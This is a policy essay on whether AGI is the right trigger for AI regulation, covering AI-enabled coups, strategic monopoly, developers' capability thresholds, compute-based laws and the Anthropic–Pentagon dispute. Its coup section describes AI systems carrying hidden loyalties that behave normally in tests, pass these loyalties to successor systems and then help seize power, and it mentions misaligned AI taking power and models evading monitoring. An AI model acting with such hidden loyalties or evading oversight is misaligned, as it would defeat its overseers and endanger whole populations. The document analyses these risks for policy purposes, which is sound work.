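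The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse or reveal the plot, as with a terrorist's accomplices. Military commanders watch one another and tend to side with whoever seems to be winning, so support can grow or collapse very suddenly. A plotter who could carry out a coup without anyone's help would not face these risks.

Amodei argues that today's autocracies are restrained by the people who carry out their orders, who will refuse to be inhumane beyond some point. AI systems need not have such limits. He imagines drones that could follow every citizen, and software that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. He also fears personalised propaganda that influences someone for years, and an AI strategist, or "virtual Bismarck", that coordinates all of this.

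Sub-AGI tools replace only some of the people whose cooperation repression requires. Suppose a police state employs 60,000 people to watch the population and 40,000 to make arrests, guard prisons and keep records. Software that replaces 95% of the watchers would cut the total from 100,000 to 43,000. The state would be cheaper to run, but it would still depend on the other 40,000, who could refuse to do their jobs. AGI could take over much of their work too.

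Some definitions of AGI exclude manual work. A system that met only those definitions could replace analysts, planners and most officials, but not soldiers or prison guards unless it had capable robots. A swarm of armed drones might replace many soldiers despite being far short of AGI. The argument therefore depends on which jobs machines can do, and AGI matters because it would do so many of them at once.

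AGI could also make a seizure of power last. Dictators fall when their supporters desert them or the economy fails, and they eventually die. If AI did the policing, fighting and paid work, a small elite would have much less to fear from desertion or strikes. The more of this work AI did, the smaller the elite could be. In the most extreme case, a single dictator, kept alive by advanced medicine, could rule the world indefinitely. He could treat people worse than most dictators dare to, because nobody would have a realistic chance of removing him.

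An elite that could not lose power might still change its mind. Britain ended its slave trade at great expense, largely because of moral pressure at home and not because enslaved people had gained the power to force it. But moral pressure works best on rulers who need public support, and AGI could remove that need.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and identify three routes.

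A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. Each replacement might look reasonable, since a machine may be cheaper and faster, and nobody dies if it is destroyed. But somebody has to decide what the machines do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. If the leader makes that decision, the armed forces may end up with nobody who would refuse an illegal order.

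Hidden loyalties are a more likely route for someone inside an AI company. A chief executive, or a few engineers with enough access, could build systems that secretly serve them but behave normally in tests. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security checks and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The danger grows if AI systems help build their successors, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on.

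The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest models. Senior people in a company or government could keep superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible. Outsiders might not know how far behind they were. If the best models also did most AI research, a modest lead could grow quickly.

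The argument that these coups require AGI is strongest for the first of the three routes, because replacing most of a government's staff requires a system that can do most of their jobs. A system with a hidden loyalty needs enough autonomy to act on it at the right time, but a hidden flaw in narrow military software could also help a plotter by disabling an army for a few hours. A plotter with exclusive access may need only a single superhuman ability, such as hacking.

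The plotters would also risk a misaligned AI taking power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* noted that they would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

### Strategic monopoly

A country could also use AI to dominate other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. A state might gain this advantage from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", even nuclear weapons no longer protect the state's rivals.

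Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back. Its submarines are hard to find and some of its missile launchers move around, so an attacker can't expect to destroy them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", locate the mobile launchers, or help to build a missile defence that stops any missiles left after a first strike. They compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, because superintelligence could speed up all military invention at once. They also fear that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Amodei likens a conflict with the only country that had powerful AI to a war between humans and mice.

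AGI may not be enough to give a state a strategic monopoly. A state with AGI and enough chips could run a huge number of copies as weapons researchers, but it would still have to build and deploy what they designed. If a rival reached AGI six months later and the new weapons took three years to deploy, the rival would have two and a half years to respond with its own AGI. A monopoly would require a longer lead, weapons that could be deployed faster, or a system that improved too fast for the rival to catch up. Cyberweapons are the most worrying because a state can deploy them without building factories.

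### Restricting access can concentrate power

Restricting access to the most capable systems is the obvious remedy if lone attackers are the main danger, but it could make things worse if the main danger is the people who control those systems, because a monopolist has nobody of equal strength to stop it.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the conflict. Let *N* be the number of independent groups with full control of an AGI. Each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, through malice or recklessness. There is also a chance *q*/*N* that one of them permanently seizes power, because rivals make this harder. As long as the risks are small, the total is roughly:

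annual risk = *pN* + *q*/*N*

If *p* is 0.01% and *q* is 20%, the risks are as follows.

| Groups with control | Catastrophe caused by one group | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 20% | About 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 45 | 0.45% | 0.44% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | About 10% | 0.02% | About 10% |

The total is lowest when *N* is about √(*q*/*p*), or 45 groups. If a permanent seizure of power were ten times as bad as the other catastrophe, the best number would rise to about 140. Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*, and a second group might help much more or much less than the model assumes. Still, there is no reason to expect the safest number to be one group or everybody.

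The risk model includes the number of groups that control a system, not the number of people who use it. A company can let 100 million customers use an AI system while it alone decides what the system refuses, who loses access and which stronger versions to keep internal. These controls limit misuse by customers but barely limit the company's own power.

The programmer George Hotz argued for distributing AI widely in a reply to Amodei. People who favour this generally argue that AI is most dangerous when only a few people have it. If citizens, companies and small countries have their own capable systems, they can check official claims, protect their computers and resist manipulation. A monopolist with good intentions today may have different intentions, or a different leader, in ten years, so it is safer never to create the monopoly.

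Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, wrote another reply to Amodei in July 2026. He believes AI may become very dangerous soon, but considers open-weight models, which anyone can download, the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier AI company, either during tests of a new model or because an employee or one of the few outsiders with access does something wrong. If he is right, keeping a model inside a company keeps it where an accident is most likely.

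Amodei's position is less restrictive than some of his critics suggest. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues in his essay that defenders against a biological attack have to detect the outbreak and then organise vaccines and treatment for large numbers of people, and much of the damage may happen before they can. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with cyberattacks if they invest enough.

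The case for wide distribution is stronger for some harms than for others. A good AI system may help someone spot propaganda or fix insecure software, but it won't stop them from catching a disease that a stranger released. Having the same model also doesn't make people equally powerful, because a government with 100,000 times as many chips as a citizen can run about 100,000 times as many copies.

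Amodei does not trust either governments or companies with powerful AI by default. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest concern, because it combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He then lists democracies with competitive AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He wants democracies to have AI weapons to defend themselves against autocracies, but only within limits. He argues that AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own people. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he is also uneasy about private control of AI and prefers joint governance to sole control by government.

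### Rivals, sabotage and shared control

All these scenarios assume that whoever controls the AGI has no opponent able to stop them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves doubt that a state could reach that position. They think rivals would see an attempt at a strategic monopoly as a threat to their survival and sabotage it, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

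This kind of deterrence works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and are willing to act. It could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give one another some insight into them. They acknowledge that fear of a rival's rise can lead to extreme ideas. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

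Sabotage also protects other states better than it protects a country's own citizens. Suppose a president used AI to replace disloyal officials but came no closer to dominating other countries. Foreign governments would have much less reason to bomb a data centre, and some might welcome the change.

Data centres are a weak point for a domestic plotter as well. They need electricity, cooling, repairs and people on site, so an AI regime would still depend on some human cooperation until robots could do that work. But a few hundred technicians are easier to select, pay and watch than an army. Disabling a data centre would also do little to stop drones that carry their own computers, like those in Amodei's scenario.

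Institutions can restore some of the protection that human refusal used to provide. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest models with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee AI companies more closely, make sure that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter who tampered with one supplier's systems would then not control the others.

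Divided control works only if the people who share it are independent. Suppose an AI system will carry out certain orders only if at least three of five officials approve. If each official has an independent 10% chance of approving an illegal order, the order goes through less than 1% of the time. If the leader has picked all five and each has a 60% chance of approving, it goes through 68% of the time, more often than if one of them decided alone. Who appoints the officials, and who can dismiss them, matters more than how many there are.

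Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. An army of such systems might be harder to corrupt than a human one, since it would not respond to fear or bribes. But anyone able to retrain the systems could remove the refusals, and a government that buys an AI system might object to limits that a private company chose.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the United States government and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over limits of this kind. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave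 up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Anthropic said that it did not question military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

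Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints.

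A serious argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute supported the government in court. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

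Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. They were terms in a contract, and the company could not see how the department used the model. This weakens the comparison with a soldier who refuses an order, because a soldier knows about the order and can decline it.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, had denied it a fair process and had no reasonable basis for the designation. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after delivery, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

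In Washington, a federal appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

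The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. As Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, the majority held that the designation was reasonable after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the company's claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

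Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

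The case shows that a supplier's refusal may offer little protection. Even Judge Lin's ruling lets the department choose another company, so one company's two restrictions can keep a government from using AI in those ways only if every other capable supplier insists on them too, or if legislators write them into law. The case involves sub-AGI models, however, and it does not show that anyone in the government planned to seize power.

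## The view that specific dangerous abilities matter, not generality

Some analysts think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear what a state could do with superintelligence, but they advise governments to base policy on whether a system has one of a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, rather than on whether it is AGI.

### Three abilities in place of a finish line

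Their argument starts from uneven capabilities. In 2024, AI models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. Because these abilities arrive at different times, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see "no clear finish line" at which anyone will have achieved AGI, and a system could threaten national security while still failing to qualify. They want governments to watch three abilities:

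- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

The first two could let a small group do harm that used to require a state. In both fields, they argue, the attacker has the advantage. A virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and the operators of power and water systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years because they can't interrupt the service.

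Automated AI research is on the list because it could produce the other two abilities, and many more, very quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

This third ability is broad. Research involves choosing problems, designing experiments, writing software and keeping a long project on course, so a system that did all of it alone would have much of what people mean by AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also keep the word "superintelligence", which they find clearer. They object to using AGI as a trigger for policy, but they do not claim that generality is harmless.

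Hendrycks later helped write the scored definition of AGI, which sets a rough threshold for reaching it. But the score is a poor guide to misuse risk. Vision and hearing count for 10% each, so a system with expert knowledge of virology that couldn't process images or sound would lose 20% of the total score and be just as dangerous.

### Superhuman in one field

The researcher Kaj Sotala made a similar argument in 2018. People fear superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to take over the world, and Sotala concluded that an AI system with only those abilities would deserve the same concern. He called these abilities "crucial capabilities" and focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How much skill is dangerous depends on the defences against it, so the same system could be a serious threat in one decade and a minor one in the next.

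Sotala was writing about AI systems that turn against people. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online publication Transformer, extends the argument to misuse. It predicts that if progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first disasters to affect a whole society will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". An expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can do anything else. The article also warns that talk of AGI gives sceptics an excuse to ignore these dangers, because anyone who thinks AGI is distant can treat all catastrophic risk as distant too. It accepts that AGI would bring risks of its own, including loss of control.

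The prediction is plausible, but it depends on the user's expertise. In the five-stage model of an attack, a system that was superb at four stages and useless at the fifth gave a novice less than a 1% chance of success. Transformer's biological example avoids this problem because the user is already an expert. Its example of a non-expert building a radioactive "dirty bomb" still has this problem, because a model's knowledge of physics would not supply the radioactive material.

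### A person and a tool together

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a dangerous AI system as one that combines advanced abilities, the capacity to plan, and an understanding of how to gain and keep power. One argument is that a single machine doesn't need all three, because a person can do the planning and a sub-AGI tool can supply the skill the person lacks. Together they have what an AGI would have, possibly years before anyone builds one.

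A weapon can do damage with little planning ability. People spent years gathering intelligence, choosing the target and preparing the attack in which Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. An intelligence agency could use a far more capable AI system in the same way. The system might be excellent at hacking and persuasion but never set its own goals, while the agency's officers decided whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond if detected.

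In the stage model, the plan's chance of success depends heavily on who uses the tool. If the tool raises the chance of success at four of the five stages to 0.99, a specialist with a 0.7 chance at the fifth completes the plan 67% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the novice. An AGI would help the specialist only modestly more than the tool does.

The difficulty is finding the specialist. Suppose that in the invented country, where 100 people would like to start an epidemic, one adult in 10,000 has the missing skill and having it is unrelated to motive. The chance that any of the 100 has it is then only about 1%, whereas an AGI would supply it to all of them. A state or a large criminal group can hire the person it needs. The composite argument is therefore strongest for organisations and weakest for the lone attackers who worry Amodei.

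Needing a human partner also limits the scale of an attack. If each copy of a system needs ten minutes of guidance an hour, one person can direct six copies, and 1,000 copies need 167 people, any of whom might reveal the plan. People who work with an AI system also send messages, move money and buy equipment, which leaves evidence for investigators. An autonomous system would need far fewer people, so a person working with a sub-AGI system comes closest to matching an AGI in a single, carefully planned operation.

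### How developers set their thresholds

AI companies have largely adopted the ability-based view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. These thresholds are stated levels of ability in one dangerous field at which extra safeguards are required. One of the 12 is the start-up Magic's "AGI Readiness Policy", so even a policy named after AGI can use thresholds for specific abilities.

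OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three fields, which are close to those of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk has to meet five criteria to join the list:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
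- Nobody could do the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each field has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. A model at "Critical" poses a real risk of opening a "qualitatively new" route to severe harm, one without precedent. This is very close to the distinction between misuse that is worse in degree and misuse that is worse in kind, but OpenAI applies it within each field and does not tie it to AGI.

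The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has separate thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, automated research, and misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

| Developer and field | What the model can do | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Have misuse safeguards before release, and strong security |
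| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws | As for High in biology, plus protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
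| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Meet either of two conditions, described below | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Have strong security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
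| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Maintain filters, access controls, security and tests of its safeguards |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare, world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply at least the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response |
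| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress through automation | Attempt ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development and submit its risk reports to outside review |

Some of these thresholds measure uplift from a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed baseline makes it easier to notice a large change that builds up in small steps. If each of five successive models were 20% more helpful than the last, none would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth would be about 2.5 times as helpful as the starting point.

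Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets levels by ability. A model at a "Critical Capability Level" could cause severe harm unless the company took further precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of these levels to the threats that need the strictest governance, and said it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. The same update merged the fields of misalignment and machine-learning research, according to the Substack analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

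### Planning returns at the top of the scale

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity shows how hard it is to keep generality out of a list of abilities. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (ways to use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

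The first condition describes extreme skill at one technical job. The second requires much more, because the model has to choose a method, organise the steps and carry them out from an instruction that might be one sentence long. A person using such a system would need to contribute little beyond the intent to do harm. The second condition therefore reintroduces autonomy and planning, which a human partner supplies in the composite argument.

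The highest thresholds in the other two fields are similar. One way for a model to reach "Critical" in biology is to complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment. In self-improvement, "Critical" means fully automated research. A system wouldn't have to be good at everything to meet any of these thresholds, but it would work within its field with much of the independence that people expect of an AGI.

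OpenAI's published evidence for GPT-6 Astra concerns the first condition. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in protected software and turned them into working exploits. Meeting one condition was enough for the label, so the label does not establish that Astra met the second, which is the ability to plan and run a new kind of attack from a general goal. A government that wanted to know whether attackers still needed skilled human partners would have to check that ability separately.

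OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", with no thresholds of its own. It defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a "High" threat. If a model reaches "High" or "Critical" in a tracked field, the company has to report on its safeguards against misalignment. The framework therefore treats autonomy mostly as something that might make a model hard to control, although autonomy would also greatly reduce the work a criminal has to do.

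### What crossing a threshold changes

The strictest response in OpenAI's framework is to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. In August 2026, when Astra seemed close to "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused only part of its work on the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many tasks remained paused while others had resumed, and that the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and judged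 its safeguards sufficient for release.

The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, although a separate security incident contributed to the delays. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, tested the model and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had called even the "High" standard "super vague", because the rule that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" a risk would sound right at any level of danger. The Substack analysis of Google DeepMind's framework similarly objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

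Competition can also weaken the response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to unilaterally. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

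This is a weakness of voluntary rules, and an AGI threshold would have it too. A company that won't stop alone when its model becomes an expert in biological weapons is unlikely to do so when the model becomes an AGI.

### Triggers in law

Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check early, ideally before it has trained and tested a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models in this category have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

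California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers specific abilities, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

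Both laws can apply to models short of AGI, but they require some generality. The EU rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, and SB 53 covers models designed to produce a broad range of outputs. A highly capable but specialized biological design tool could fall outside both, however dangerous it was. Such tools may also need much less computing power than a large language model.

A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes a worse guide to dangerous abilities as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year and the requirement falls to a third each year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold, and after three about 3.7 × 10²⁴, well below it. Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more harmless models.

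Both laws change which risks a developer must consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with them, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risk areas covered. GovAI, in turn, credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

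### What a wrong trigger costs

A government that required safeguards only for AGI might act too late. Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity while it still struggled with ordinary office work, so a rule based on the definition in OpenAI's charter would probably not have applied to it. The safeguards would then have been missing when Astra's hacking ability first made them necessary.

The trigger might also never take effect, because people would keep arguing about the test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Another proposed test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, is whether a machine can go into a stranger's home and make coffee. A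 system with no body would fail that test no matter how much it knew about viruses. Companies would also have a financial reason to dispute the result if passing brought expensive duties.

A list of abilities has the opposite weakness, because it covers only what its authors thought of and decided to keep. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Social manipulation was one of Sotala's three main examples, and it appears in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. There, the company describes its approach as exploratory and prefers to monitor use after release. Manipulation fits OpenAI's criteria badly because it is hard to measure and may cause harm slowly. Those criteria make the list easier to test but less complete, since gradual harm can still be severe.

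Lists of dangerous abilities also tend to cover lone attackers better than coups. A president who replaced disloyal officials with AI systems would need those systems to be competent administrators, but they might have no special skill in virology or hacking. Anthropic's policy comes closer than most to covering this danger. At its threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers have controls strong enough to stop their own staff, up to the chief executive, from getting around the rules on use.

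Skills can also be dangerous in combination when none would cause concern alone. Suppose a crime has three stages, each in a different field, and an unaided criminal has a 0.2 chance of completing each one. A regulator tests each field separately and acts if a model raises the chance of success in that field to 0.9.

| System | Chance at each stage | Threshold crossed? | Chance that the crime succeeds |
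|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | No | 0.8% |
| Specialist | 0.95, 0.2, 0.2 | Yes | 3.8% |
| Generalist | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | No | 51% |

The regulator would restrict the specialist and release the generalist, which is 13 times as useful to this criminal. Testing whole tasks would help, and some current thresholds cover a complete process, such as making and using a biological weapon. But developers choose those processes field by field, so the thresholds might not cover a plot that combined forged documents, bribery and a moderately good cyberattack.

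False alarms do harm too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work on defending computers. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as harmful as restricting a safe one, it is better to restrict a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. This supports OpenAI's practice of sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. But if every new model has at least a 1% chance of being dangerous in some field, the same reasoning would justify restricting them all, so even a very cautious regulator would benefit from better tests.

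### Regulating the combination

Aguirre would regulate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence directly. A system strong in all three can replace a person instead of assisting one. In his view, it would also absorb power from people, including those who thought they controlled it. He proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of these properties, and strict liability for the developers and operators of systems that are strong in all three. Developers would then have a reason to leave one out, for example by building a highly intelligent system that works only in medicine or a general one that can't act without supervision.

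Analysts using this approach would notice the generalist in the table above. The approach also follows from the composite argument, since a system that lacks one of the three properties needs a person to make up for it, and that person can fail, refuse or get caught.

Aguirre wants anything that governments prohibit to be defined as precisely as possible, and the bans to be practical to enforce. Computing power suits such bans because officials can count and audit it, and because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. Chips could carry hardware that reveals their location, limits which other chips they can connect to, or stops them working unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence.

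But computing power does not measure the combination itself. Auto-GPT, the program behind ChaosGPT, gave an existing language model more autonomy without new training. A regulator that checked only the original model would have missed the change, so rules on the combination would also have to cover the software around a model.

The three properties are also harder to test than knowledge of a particular virus. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework attempts to test for them. A model reaches its top tier for loss of control if it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. The first two criteria come close to a definition of AGI. However, OpenAI uses this tier to judge whether people could lose control of a model, and its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks still treat each field separately. It also describes most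 of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

A rule on the combination would miss a narrow tool that helped an expert design a pathogen, while a list of dangerous abilities could cover that tool but might miss a system that was fairly good at everything. A government could therefore use both rules and act when a system met either one. That would catch more dangerous systems than either rule alone, but it would also produce more false alarms.

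## The view that there is no sharp threshold

Lists of dangerous abilities replace the single threshold of AGI with several thresholds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that crossing any such threshold, including AGI, suddenly changes the world. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it changes society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They present this view as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

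### From a new model to a changed world

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products across the economy. Each stage has its own pace. They accept that a sudden improvement in methods is quite possible, but it does not directly produce a sudden economic change. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread.

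They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a feedback loop in which better performance produced better data. AlphaZero needed only hours because it could play against itself without putting anyone at risk. Self-driving cars needed over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

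A follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), applies this to declarations of AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have neither an obvious point of completion nor an immediate effect. The Manhattan Project had both, since a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the weapon affected the war almost at once. They call a company's announcement that it has built AGI "not an actionable event", because it would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

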